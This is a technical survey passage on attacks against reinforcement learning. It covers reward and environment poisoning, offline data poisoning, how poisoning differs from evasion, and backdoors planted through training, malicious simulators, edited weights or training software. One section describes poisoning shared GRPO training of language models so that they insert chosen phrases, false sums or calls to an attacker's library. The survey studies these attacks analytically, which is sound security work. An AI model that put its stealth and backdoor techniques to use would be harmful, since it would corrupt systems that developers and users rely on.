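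The adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But larger changes helped the fixed attacks only a little, and on longer chains the effort they required grew exponentially with the number of states, compared with linearly for the adaptive attacks. When both attackers could change rewards by only 0.1, the adaptive attacker lost its advantage, because steering an agent toward states it would otherwise avoid takes large false rewards.

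If the changes are small enough, the attack must fail. Changing every reward by at most Δ moves the learned Q-values by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run. The learner therefore still finds the best policy if

$\Delta < \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,g$

where g is the smallest gap, over all states, between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. On the five-state chain this threshold is 0.0069. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also prove that an attacker with more than 0.132 can always succeed there. Between the two thresholds the theory gives no answer, but their attacks still worked at 0.1.

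### Poisoning deep reinforcement learning

These methods need a list of every state, which can't be made for an Atari game or a walking robot. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) designed attacks that work without one. Their attacker sees each state, action and reward and can change the reward, but knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's dynamics.

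The attacker picks a policy at random before training begins. In the action-inducing attack, the attacker penalises the agent whenever its action differs too much from the one this random policy would take. In the action-evasion attack, the attacker penalises actions that are too similar to the random policy's. The agent learns to avoid some arbitrary action in every state, which is often enough to ruin its performance. For example, an agent in a maze with only one way through will never get out if it learns to avoid the correct turn at one junction.

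Both attacks exploit how a learner explores. After a few penalties, the agent mostly stops trying the penalised actions, so it has little chance to discover their true rewards and the attacker seldom has to intervene again.

Xu, Zeng and Singh tested the attacks on six learning algorithms, including PPO and two DQN variants, in eight simulated control tasks. The attacker could corrupt between 0.5% and 20% of training steps, and the total corruption in an episode had to stay below the difference between the best and worst possible returns. They judged each attack by the best policy the agent found at any point in training, which is a demanding test. In most cases, at least one of the two attacks clearly lowered this policy's performance. Both did badly against one DQN variant on Lunar Lander.

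Corrupting rewards at random moments usually had little effect. If all episodes have the same length, it shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

Under these budgets, the attacker could corrupt only a few rewards, but could change each by more than the difference in average reward per step between the best and worst policies. Someone who plotted the rewards might well notice such changes, even if they affected only one step in 200.

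A random policy is enough to prevent learning, but it doesn't let the attacker choose what the agent learns. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the random policy with one the attacker wants the agent to learn. In tasks with continuous actions, the penalty shrinks as the agent's action gets closer to the target policy's action, which guides the agent toward it. The agent gradually learned actions close to the target policy's, even when the attacker had a small budget.

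Sun, Huo and Huang's attacker intercepts each batch of experience before a policy-gradient learner such as PPO updates on it, and can corrupt the states, actions or rewards. The attacker can corrupt only a limited number of batches, so it calculates how far the same amount of corruption would move the policy in each update and targets the updates where the policy would move most. It also trains a critic on the genuine data, because the learner's value estimates become unreliable under attack.

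In tests on five control tasks, this attack lowered rewards more than random corruption did, and choosing when to attack helped in almost every case. Random corruption sometimes improved the learner's performance. Sun, Huo and Huang also tried a version of Behzadan and Munir's 2017 attack on DQN training, which perturbs each state to produce a target action. It mostly failed against policy-gradient learners because they sample actions from a probability distribution. If an attacker raises the target action's probability to 51%, the learner still takes other actions 49% of the time.

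#### Changing the training environment

An attacker often can't alter the rewards, for example when a robot computes them from internal sensors. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, therefore change only the environment's dynamics. They model the attack as two levels of MDP. In the lower one, the victim learns as usual. In the upper one, the state is the victim's current policy, and the attacker's action is a change to the environment. The attacker acts at intervals and is penalized both for altering the environment and for any remaining difference between the victim's policy and the target policy.

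The victim had to cross a small grid of hilly terrain, and the attacker wanted it to take a particular route. Raising or lowering a cell changed the probability that the victim could step into it. By the end of training, the victim took the action the attacker wanted in 95% of the target states. The adaptive reward attack of Zhang, Ma and colleagues achieved 85%, and a version without its guidance towards target states achieved 40%.

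This attack also transferred between learning algorithms. When Xu, Wang and colleagues trained the attacker against one of three algorithms and used it against the others, it still succeeded in more than 80% of target states. This makes sense because the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm mainly affects how quickly the agent finds it. Attackers trained on a Q-learning agent transferred best. The researchers attribute this partly to Q-learning's wider exploration, but that explanation is tentative because they list the same exploration rate for all three algorithms.

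In a harder test, the attacker had to infer the victim's policy from its movements. The attack took longer but was eventually just as successful. The target route still led to the victim's destination, so the experiment measures control over the victim more than harm to it. Xu, Wang and colleagues call the setting quite simplistic.

### Poisoning recorded experience

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who interferes during data collection, and so may corrupt whole trajectories, from one who edits individual transitions afterwards. The attacker does not have to account for the agent's exploration, though what the agent learns still depends on what the dataset covers.

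*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) attacks this coverage. A driving dataset, for example, consists mostly of driving straight ahead, with a few turns that the policy needs. The attacker trains an agent on the clean data, uses its network to group similar situations and actions, and looks for rare sequences of these groups. The attacker then alters the rare sequences slightly so that they resemble common ones, and the learner loses its few examples of turning.

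Changing 1% of the data by 5% reduced the agent's performance by 90%. An attacker with access to 1% of the dataset achieved 86% of the effect of one with full access. Zhou and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the learner's errors that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence when coverage is poor. The experiments are stronger evidence for the method, because an upper bound doesn't show that errors actually grow this fast.

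*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also concentrates the corruption on a few influential records, but selects them by temporal-difference error, the gap between the learner's value estimate and the reward plus the value of the next state. It puts most of the budget on transitions where this error is large, because they influence learning the most.

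*When Critics Disagree* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an online learner that controls a wireless network. The learner has more than one critic, and the attacker lowers rewards only when the critics' estimates disagree, though not every time they do. The irregular timing makes the attack harder to spot, but the attacker needs the critics' estimates or a good substitute.

### Environments that resist poisoning

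Rakhsha and colleagues could teach any policy because they could set each action's reward separately. An attacker has less freedom when the learner generalises. Suppose an agent chooses between speeds of 0, 1 and 2 and assumes that reward is a linear function of speed. The attacker can teach it to prefer 0 or 2, but no set of false rewards will make it prefer 1, because no linear function has its only maximum in the middle.

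*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for vulnerability to reward poisoning in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The test is whether there are false rewards that are consistent with the features, leave the target actions' rewards unchanged and make each target action strictly better than its alternatives. If such rewards exist, the attacker can teach the target policy with an average amount of tampering per episode that shrinks towards zero. If they don't, the attacker must keep tampering at a steady rate, even against a standard learner with no defences.

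Realistic tasks aren't linear, so they used a learning algorithm that builds an approximately linear description of its task. They tested the attack on Half-Cheetah, Mountain Car and Pendulum, with target behaviours that included making the cheetah run backwards. For each task, they collected 100 learned descriptions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attack taught the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

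The same task could fall into either class, depending on the description the algorithm learned. A developer therefore can't call Half-Cheetah itself robust on this evidence, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues offer no guarantee for the original, non-linear task. Robustness is also specific to one target policy. In the example with three speeds, an attacker who fails to teach speed 1 can still teach speed 0.

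### How much access is realistic?

The adaptive attack makes the strongest of these assumptions, that the attacker can read the learner's Q-values at every step. An intruder with that much access to a training run could probably change the parameters directly. Knowing the full MDP is also a strong assumption for a physical system or a market, but a weaker one when the victim trains in a public simulator. Sun, Huo and Huang's attacker doesn't need to know the MDP, but must be able to rewrite whole batches of experience after they are collected and before the victim learns from them. Even their black-box attacker knows which learning algorithm the victim uses.

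An attacker could plausibly change the reward signal when rewards come from the public, such as the clicks that a recommendation system may learn from. Zhang, Ma and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to make racist remarks shortly after its release. But one user supplies only a small part of the feedback, whereas most of these experiments let the attacker change the reward at any step. Adding poisoned data to a public dataset requires the least access, but the attack depends on a developer using that data.

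Shared training gives outsiders another way to corrupt learning. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied language models that several participants train together with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The participants generate a group of answers to each question and exchange them, and a fixed rule scores each answer, mostly by whether the final result is correct. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If half the answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Every word in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

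A malicious participant can submit correct answers that contain extra content, and the honest models learn that content along with the solution. The attack doesn't corrupt the scoring rule. With one malicious participant in four, honest models inserted a chosen phrase in almost 100% of their answers after about 40 rounds of training. Attempts to make them insert a false sum, 2 + 2 = 5, succeeded about 90% of the time, and attempts to make them insert calls to an attacker's software library succeeded more than 50% of the time.

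*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) excludes this attack from its threat model because it assumes that a trusted company runs all of the training. Under that assumption, an attacker who can corrupt only human preference labels has nothing to corrupt in GRPO with rule-based scoring, which doesn't use those labels. An attacker who can edit the reference answers could still change the rewards.

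## What separates the two threat models

Whether the victim's parameters depend on what the attacker did is a better criterion for telling evasion from poisoning than timing, which doesn't settle the question alone. If training were run again with the same random seed but no attacker, the final parameters would be the same for an evasion attack but different for a poisoning attack, which tampers with the learner's experience.

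*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes exploratory and causative attacks on classifiers as two games. In both, the attacker selects test data for the classifier the defender trains. In the causative game, the attacker also influences the training data, so the same attacker can both poison and evade.

We can separate the two kinds of harm with a little algebra. Let θ₀ be the parameters the victim would have learned without an attacker, and θ₁ the parameters it did learn. Let V be the expected return in deployment, either with no interference (clean) or with it (attacked). The total loss is then

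$V(\theta_0,\text{clean}) - V(\theta_1,\text{attacked}) = [V(\theta_0,\text{clean}) - V(\theta_1,\text{clean})] + [V(\theta_1,\text{clean}) - V(\theta_1,\text{attacked})]$

The first bracket is the loss from corrupted parameters, and the second is the loss from interference during deployment. Under pure evasion, θ₁ = θ₀, so the first bracket is zero. Under pure poisoning, nobody interferes with the deployed policy, so the second is zero.

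Some attacks are hard to classify by the criterion. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack that edits the weights of a trained network, so the parameters depend on the attacker even though the training data is unaltered. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that keep learning from rewards while their parameters stay fixed, so false rewards can mislead them at test time.

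### False observations during and after learning

The criterion is easiest to check by comparing attacks that use the same channel at different times. Behzadan and Munir's policy induction attack alters the frames a DQN sees while it learns Pong. The attacker can't change the score, the parameters or the training algorithm.

The attacker first trains a separate DQN to lose at Pong, then trains a replica of the victim on the victim's observations. For each frame, the attacker finds the move the losing DQN would make and computes a small change to the frame that makes the replica choose that move. The victim receives the altered frame and learns from it. A DQN updates its estimate for an action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next frame, so altering that frame corrupts what the victim learns about the previous action.

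In Behzadan and Munir's experiment, the victim's score soon fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the experiment. But they measured the score while they were still altering the frames, so the result doesn't separate the effect of corrupted training from the effect of test-time evasion. The same frames might have fooled a network whose training had not been corrupted.

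Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQNs on Breakout and Pong until their scores had nearly levelled off, then perturbed each later training observation with a fixed probability. The attacker knew the network's weights and used FGSM with a limit of 0.004 per pixel. Behzadan and Munir then tested the policies on clean frames, which separates the effect of the training-time attack from that of perturbing observations at test time.

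Policies trained with 80% or 100% of their observations perturbed played very badly on clean frames, while those trained with 20% or 40% perturbed played almost as well as the original policy. During training, the scores of the less heavily attacked policies dropped at first and then recovered while the attack continued, perhaps because the replay memory had collected enough perturbed frames to learn from. The heavily attacked policies might also have recovered with more training.

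Behzadan and Munir then attacked every frame at test time, using the same perturbation limit. Policies trained under attack withstood this better than normally trained ones. The criterion classifies an attack by how it works, regardless of whether it succeeds. The lighter training-time attack counts as poisoning because it changed the parameters, even though it left the victim better protected against evasion.

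### Another agent, during and after learning

Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit a frozen victim. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues also let the attacker control another agent's actions, but the victim is still learning. The attacker tries to make the victim learn a particular target policy while changing the other agent's usual behaviour as little as possible.

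A one-step game illustrates this. The other agent, called the peer, can play A or B but normally plays only A. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer's move, 0 for a mismatch, and r for doing nothing. Suppose r = 0.6, and the attacker wants doing nothing to earn the victim at least 0.05 more on average than either move. The attacker makes the peer play A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time. Playing A now earns the victim 0.55 on average and playing B earns 0.45, so it learns to do nothing. If the developer then freezes the victim's policy and the peer goes back to always playing A, the victim still does nothing and earns 0.6 per round instead of the 1 it would earn by playing A.

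An evasion attacker waits until the victim has learned to play A and its policy is frozen, then makes the peer play B. The victim earns 0 while this continues, and 1 again as soon as the peer returns to normal. Evasion reduces the victim's reward more per round in this example, but poisoning keeps reducing it by 0.4 per round after the attacker has stopped.

Poisoning is also harder than evasion. Whatever mixture the peer plays, the victim can earn at least 0.5 by choosing the peer's more frequent move. If r is 0.4, the peer therefore cannot teach the victim to do nothing, but evasion works exactly as before.

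In larger games, the two attacks also differ in how hard they are to compute. An attacker facing a frozen victim solves an ordinary MDP, which is efficient when the states are few enough to list. For the training-time attack, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether the peer can teach the victim a given target policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. The peer's behaviour affects both the rewards for the victim's actions and how often the victim reaches each state, so the attacker has to account for both at once.

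### How the differences follow

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | inputs, actuators or surroundings of the running policy | rewards, dynamics or data used in learning |
| What the attacker optimises | the return of a fixed policy | what the learner will learn |
| Unit of the budget | change per step, or steps per episode | change or share of data over a training run |
| When harm appears | during the attack | in deployment, perhaps long after the attack |
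| How long it lasts | as long as the altered input or its physical effects | until someone retrains or replaces the policy |
| Result of a clean test | normal | poor, unless the fault is confined to rare situations |
| Repair | remove the alteration and undo any damage | retrain on clean data or restore an earlier version |

An evasion attacker can treat the policy's parameters as fixed, while a poisoner tries to change them, so they can pursue different goals. Demontis and colleagues list lowering the return and steering the agent to a chosen state among the goals an attacker can achieve by controlling only test data, whereas teaching the agent a new policy requires control over training data.

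Test-time and training-time attack budgets have different units because a frozen policy responds to each observation as it arrives, while a learner combines all its experience into one set of parameters. In *The Faults in Our π\*s*, Behzadan and Munir express an observation budget as a maximum number of altered pixels per step, or as at most one altered frame in every N frames. Poisoning budgets usually limit the total tampering over a training run.

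The harm from both evasion and training-time attacks usually appears in deployment. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), makes this point about attacks that stop a system from doing its job, which may begin in training or deployment. Under evasion, the interference and the harm normally occur in the same episode, so an investigator can look for both together, whereas a poisoner may have finished months before anyone sees a failure.

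#### What a clean test can show

Suppose a developer runs an acceptance test on a policy for the toy MDP, with true rewards and no interference. A policy that will later face an evasion attack chooses STOP and earns 10. Evasion doesn't change the policy's parameters, so no clean test can distinguish it from a policy that won't be attacked. A policy trained with a false reward of 9 for BAD chooses ON and then BAD, earns −18, and fails the test.

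The test works only if it uses the true rewards. If the developer runs it in the poisoned environment, the same policy appears to earn 11 and looks better than the healthy one.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, say that poisoning which lowers overall performance is often immediately evident. A narrower attack may go unnoticed at first. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to go astray only when it meets a yellow car. It will drive normally in a test unless a yellow car appears.

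The toy MDP allows a similar attack. If the false reward for BAD is 7 instead of 9, ON followed by BAD appears to earn 9, which is still less than the 10 from STOP. The agent learns to play BAD in T but keeps choosing STOP in S, so it never reaches T and passes the clean test with a return of 10. If an attacker later forces ON once in an episode, the return falls to −18, compared with 7 for a healthy policy under the same intervention.

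The first bracket, the loss from poisoning, is zero. The second, the loss from interference, is 28, but most of that loss would not have occurred without the poisoning. A clean test measures only the first bracket, so it can miss damage that appears only when poisoning is combined with evasion.

#### Recovery and repair

Undoing the attacker's alterations doesn't remove the weakness that evasion exploited. That usually takes new training or a defence around the policy. Against poisoning, *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) suggests detecting bad data and using training methods that reduce its influence. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) proposes a test-time defence against hidden triggers that needs neither retraining nor clean data.

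### Counting interventions

In the toy MDP, both attacks can lower the return from 10 to −18, so we can compare how many alterations each needs to do the same damage. Evasion takes two altered observations in every episode, one in S to make the agent choose ON and one in T to make it choose BAD. This assumes that suitable observations exist within the attacker's budget. Poisoning takes K altered rewards during training and none afterwards. K includes every false reward for BAD, both while the agent is discovering it and as it continues to train on it.

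After N deployed episodes, the evasion attacker has made 2N alterations and the poisoner K. Poisoning is cheaper by this count once

$N > K/2$

If K is 1,200, for example, both attackers have made 1,200 alterations after 600 episodes. The evasion attacker must make two more in every later episode, while the poisoner doesn't need to make any.

But an altered reward and an altered observation needn't cost the same. Let $c_p$ be the price of altering a reward, $c_e$ the price of altering an observation, and $F_p$ and $F_e$ the fixed costs of gaining access and preparing each attack. The break-even point becomes

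$N = \dfrac{F_p - F_e + K c_p}{2 c_e}$

If both attacks take the same effort to set up and altering a reward takes ten times as much effort as altering an observation, poisoning takes less total effort only after 6,000 episodes. A fleet of 100 machines running the same poisoned policy reaches that total after 60 episodes each. An evasion attacker would have to reach every machine, unless one physical alteration affected them all.

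The two attacks also differ in timing. The poisoner makes all K alterations before knowing whether the developer will deploy the policy. If the policy's return is −18 in an untampered acceptance test, the developer will presumably reject it, and the poisoner's 1,200 alterations will never affect a deployed episode. The evasion attacker can wait for an episode that matters, such as a single race or flight, and make two alterations.

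Every alteration also carries some risk of discovery. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of alerting someone, the poisoner has about a 30% chance of making all 1,200 unnoticed, while an attack on a single episode has a 99.8% chance. The number of interventions doesn't measure the real risks, which could easily favour the poisoner, since a developer may watch a deployed robot more closely than millions of training rewards.

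### Does the harm end when the attacker leaves?

It seems natural to say that evasion stops doing harm once the attacker has gone. The argument has four premises:

1. Evasion leaves the policy's parameters unchanged.
2. With unchanged parameters, the policy responds to normal observations as it did before.
3. Observations return to normal when the attacker leaves.
4. A policy that responds normally earns its normal return.

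The first is true by definition. The second holds for a policy without memory, but *ARB4WM* suggests that an agent with memory may need some clean frames before it recovers.

Observations don't always return to normal once the attacker leaves. Wang, Han and colleagues mounted a printed patch in view of a robot arm, where it would keep disrupting the task with no one present.

Treating the attack as ongoing while the patch is in place changes the argument, because the harm would then end when someone removes the patch. The owner may first have to work out that a picture on the table is the cause.

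Irreversible damage is a problem for the last premise. One test-time goal that Demontis and colleagues describe is to make a car turn the wrong way in a curve and hit the guardrail. The attacker may need only a few false frames. Afterwards the camera works and the policy's parameters are unchanged, but the car is wrecked. The toy MDP leaves out this possibility because every episode restarts in S, and most published experiments also reset between episodes.

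An evasion attack leaves the policy itself undamaged. If the same parameters were loaded into an intact car with its memory cleared and a camera that had not been tampered with, the car would drive as well as it did before the attack. A policy poisoned during training would still have its fault.

Feeding false frames to a deployed policy counts as evasion only for the version in service during the attack. If the developer trains the next version on the recorded false frames, the same interference counts as poisoning of that version, even if the attacker never intended it.

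### Does poisoning always need more access?

Many people can approach a deployed robot or play against a public Go program, while a company may train its policies privately. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that interfering with training isn't always feasible. But it also notes that existing test-time attacks typically assume broad knowledge of the victim, which attackers often lack in deployment.

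Poisoning doesn't always require more access than evasion, and public training data are the simplest example. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* observes that an attacker usually can't get into an existing training database but may be able to supply new data, for instance by submitting malware to a repository that collects it. Vassilev and colleagues say that attackers can also manipulate the internet data used in large-scale training.

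Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who sends harmless messages containing the words of a future advertisement in a different order. A filter that ignores word order and retrains on incoming mail may learn to let the advertisement through. Both this attack and evading the filter require only the ability to send email.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious developer who releases a simulator for others to train reinforcement-learning policies in. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo receive an action and return the next state, while the user's code calculates the reward. The attacker therefore can't read or change rewards, and doesn't know what task the user will choose.

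Rathbun and colleagues' attack, Daze, occasionally adds a signal to the state the simulator returns. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulation continues as if the signal had never appeared. Otherwise, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps. Random actions do badly at almost any task, so the agent learns to take the chosen action when it sees the signal. The researchers transferred a policy trained this way to a small wheeled robot, which crossed an intersection safely without the signal and crashed when it appeared.

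An outsider can also supply a ready-made agent for the victim to train against. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this agent sees only what an ordinary player would see and makes only legal moves. When the victim gives a chosen response to the attacker's signal, the agent rewards it by deliberately losing. With 3% of the training data corrupted, the victim gave that response to the signal more than 90% of the time in the most successful cases, and its return fell by as much as 80%.

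Both attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a signal appears, so somebody must also produce the signal in deployment. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data. Both attacks are therefore imperfect counterexamples, though Liu and colleagues' attacker only has to play the game at each stage. Mohammadi and colleagues' attacker needs no access after training ends.

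The simulator's author also has more power than Daze uses. Code running inside a developer's training process could perhaps read the rewards from memory or alter the network directly. The experiment shows that very limited interference is enough, which matters for a developer who isolates the simulator from the rest of the training system, but it doesn't show that the simulator's author is a low-access attacker in the ordinary sense.

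Evasion and training-time attacks differ in how freely the attacker can choose a victim, though neither always needs more access than the other. An evasion attacker can target a particular car or program. Someone who publishes a poisoned simulator or dataset has to wait for a developer to adopt it, and may never reach the intended target. If a developer trains only on its own data, in its own simulator and against its own agents, an outsider who can't break in is limited to evasion.

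## Backdoors, altered weights and policies that keep adapting

The signal that sets off a backdoor is called its trigger. Planting the backdoor is poisoning, because it changes the policy's parameters, while setting it off means altering the policy's input in deployment, as an evasion attacker does. The two steps can happen months apart, and different people can carry them out.

### Success and stealth

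Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success and its stealth. Attack success is the probability π(a⁺|δ(s)), averaged over states, that the policy takes the attacker's chosen action a⁺ in δ(s), which is state s with the trigger added. Stealth is how close the policy's return is to that of a cleanly trained policy when the trigger is absent. A backdoor can score almost perfectly on both because they are measured on different inputs.

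Testing a policy on clean inputs, without the backdoor's trigger, measures only how well the backdoor stays hidden. Suppose an attacker trains the agent in the toy MDP to choose QUIT whenever the image of state S has a small mark in the corner. The agent earns 0 when the mark is present, but in every test without the mark it chooses STOP and earns 10. To find the fault, the developer would have to show the agent the mark without knowing what it looks like.

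In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor in a simulated racing car that learned by imitating recorded driving. They added a red 3 × 3 pixel patch to 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, about 2.3% of all the data, and did not change the recorded actions. The trained policy accelerated on 96% of frames with the patch, against a baseline of 31%. Its average reward on clean drives was 839, compared with 841 without poisoning.

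A backdoor attack can have a high success rate and still do little harm, since accelerating on a straight road is usually fine. When Kalra and colleagues showed the patch at 100 random moments, the reward fell only from 833 to 795. When they waited until the policy was almost certain of some other action, the reward fell to about −4,700, though this varied widely between drives. Someone using a backdoor therefore has to choose when to attack, as an evasion attacker does.

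### A planted trigger and a weakness found later

An evasion attacker searches for an input that the trained network handles badly, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the input first and trains the network to handle it badly. The backdoor attacker needs some influence over training, but in deployment needs no gradients, queries or copy of the victim, and can use the same simple patch every time.

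One way to tell a backdoor from a test-time evasion attack is to show the same input to a cleanly trained policy. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) did this in *TrojDRL*, an early demonstration of backdoors in deep reinforcement learning. They stamped a patch in the corner of Atari frames in as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. On those frames, they gave the agent a reward of 1 for the target action and −1 for any other.

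In Breakout, the policies with this kind of backdoor lost a life within about 25 frames, on average, once the patch appeared. A normal policy lasted 723 frames with the patch on screen, so the patch was harmful only because of the backdoor training. Without the patch, all the policies lasted more than 600 frames.

The comparison is harder when the trigger is a behaviour. *Plan2Cleanse* describes BackdooRL, an earlier attack on two-player contests that is triggered by a particular sequence of moves by the opponent. To a spectator, this would look much like the adversarial policies of Gleave and colleagues, because in both cases an opponent makes odd but legal moves and the victim collapses. An investigator could try the moves on a cleanly trained policy, but if that policy collapsed too, the cause might be a weakness that both policies had developed naturally.

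### Rewards adjusted after the episode

TrojDRL's fixed rewards don't always work. In the toy MDP, an attacker might use them to teach the agent to choose QUIT when the mark appears in S. QUIT then gives a reward of 1, while STOP and ON each give −1. But ON leads to T, where GOOD gives 5, so ON is worth 4 in total and the agent learns to choose it instead of QUIT.

A fixed reward above 2.5 would solve the problem here. But *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) constructs tasks in which fixed rewards fail whatever their size. In one of them, a slower route gives the agent more chances to see the trigger and collect the false reward, so the agent prefers that route and performs worse on the clean task.

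Their own attack, also called SleeperNets, waits until an episode is over. The attacker picks a few of the recorded steps, adds the trigger to the stored observations and rewrites the stored rewards before the agent learns from them. In the idealised version, the reward at a triggered step becomes

$r'_t = \mathbb{1}[a_t = a^+] - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$

The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The second term cancels the future reward the agent expects. In the toy MDP, QUIT is now worth 1, STOP is worth 0, and ON is worth −5 + 5 = 0, so the agent learns QUIT.

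The attacker also changes the previous step's reward, so that arriving in a triggered state is worth exactly as much as arriving in the same state without the trigger. The agent then has no reason to seek or avoid the trigger. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove that, under these rewards, an optimal policy always takes the target action when it sees the trigger and is still optimal on the clean task. A real attacker doesn't know V, but can estimate it from the later rewards in the episode, which is why the attacker waits until the episode has been recorded.

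The attack was tested on PPO agents in six tasks, including merging on a motorway, trading bitcoin and playing Breakout. Averaged over three training runs, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in every task, and clean returns were at least 96.5% of normal. A version of TrojDRL with the same access had success rates between 57% and 99.8%.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea report poisoning rates below 0.05%, and only 0.001% in Breakout. The rates are so low partly because the attacker stops poisoning whenever the backdoor is working perfectly. Each change may still be conspicuous, since the method sets no upper limit on a false reward and a developer who looked for outliers might find it. The attacker must also have broken into the machine that runs the training.

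### A backdoor that never touches the rewards

Daze, the malicious simulator from 2026, works without such a break-in. Suppose it sometimes shows the mark in state S of the toy MDP, with QUIT again as the target action. An agent that chooses QUIT can then choose again without the mark, so it is still able to stop and earn 10. Any other choice leads to a random action worth 10, 0 or 7, which averages about 5.7.

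The agent learns to choose QUIT at the mark because doing so doesn't reduce its reward in training. In deployment nothing cancels the action, and the agent earns 0.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that this works if acting at random is always worse than acting well. Under that assumption, an optimal policy in the malicious simulator takes the target action at every trigger and is also optimal on the genuine task. The assumption is mild, and they argue that the attack should usually still work despite small violations, such as a choice between two equally good routes.

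Attack success rates were between 92% and 98.5% in three simulated robot tasks, with the trigger on 1% of training steps, and between 97.6% and 99.9% in four Atari games, with the trigger on 0.3% of steps. Returns without the trigger stayed close to normal, although the poisoned Half Cheetah policy scored 1,628, compared with 1,736 for an unpoisoned one.

Daze did much better than SleeperNets in the robot tasks, where SleeperNets never exceeded 7.5%. But SleeperNets was designed for discrete actions, and it reached 100% every time in the Atari games. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt it to continuous actions for the robot tasks, and they acknowledge that a better adaptation might be possible.

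The trigger in the three robot tasks was an extra number in the observation, which a network can recognise far more easily than a pattern in a camera image. The physical robots provide useful evidence because their policies used images from a depth camera. Besides the wheeled robot that crashed at an intersection, a Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply and dropped the ball when the trigger appeared. These physical tests were demonstrations, and the success rates of 92% and 93% for the two tasks come from simulation.

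*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also reports a backdoor on a real robot, a TurtleBot3, with printed triggers. It points out that a printed pattern changes only what the camera records, while a robot also uses other kinds of measurement. If the policy learned the trigger together with particular values of those other measurements, it may not respond when the values are different, a difficulty that simulated attacks tend to hide.

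### Weights edited after training

All of these backdoors enter the policy's weights through training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* presents InfrectroRL, an attack that requires no training. The attacker edits some of the weights of a trained policy and distributes the file, for instance by uploading it to a public repository under a name close to the original. This takes no training data and only minutes of computing.

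The edit turns one neuron in each layer into part of a switch. The first of these neurons ignores everything outside a small patch of the image and produces a positive output only if the patch matches the trigger almost exactly. With a patch of three pixels, each between 0 and 1, it might compute

$q = \max(0,\; 4x_1 - 3x_2 + 5x_3 - 8.9)$

The pattern (1, 0, 1) gives 9 − 8.9 = 0.1. If the first pixel drops to 0.95, the sum is negative and the output is 0. Edited weights in the later layers amplify the 0.1 until it determines the action.

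In six Atari games, the edited policies took the target action at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present, and their returns fell by 73% to 100%. Without the trigger, they matched the original policies in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, but reached only 94% of the original score in Beam Rider, 87% in Seaquest and 85% in Q\*bert. Some loss is expected because the neurons used for the switch no longer perform their original function. A developer who had trained the policy could notice a 15% drop, but someone who had only downloaded it would have no original score for comparison.

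Judged by whether the parameters depend on the attacker, InfrectroRL belongs with poisoning, although the attacker acts after training and corrupts no experience.

In TrojanentRL, the same paper's other attack, the attacker supplies a malicious version of the rollout buffer, the piece of training software that holds recent experience. The buffer plants the backdoor each time a developer trains a policy with it, so retraining from scratch doesn't remove it. TrojanentRL was less reliable than InfrectroRL, with attack success above 96% in three games but only 23% to 31% in the other three.

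| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker alters | What the owner has to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation attack | deployment | the policy's input | nothing in the policy |
| SleeperNets | training | stored experience | the policy |
| TrojanentRL | before training | training software | the software, then the policy |
| InfrectroRL | after training | the weights | the weight file |

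### Learning without changing a parameter

An online learner keeps updating its policy while in use, so a single false observation can be both evasion and poisoning. It misleads the agent when it arrives and then becomes part of the experience the agent learns from.

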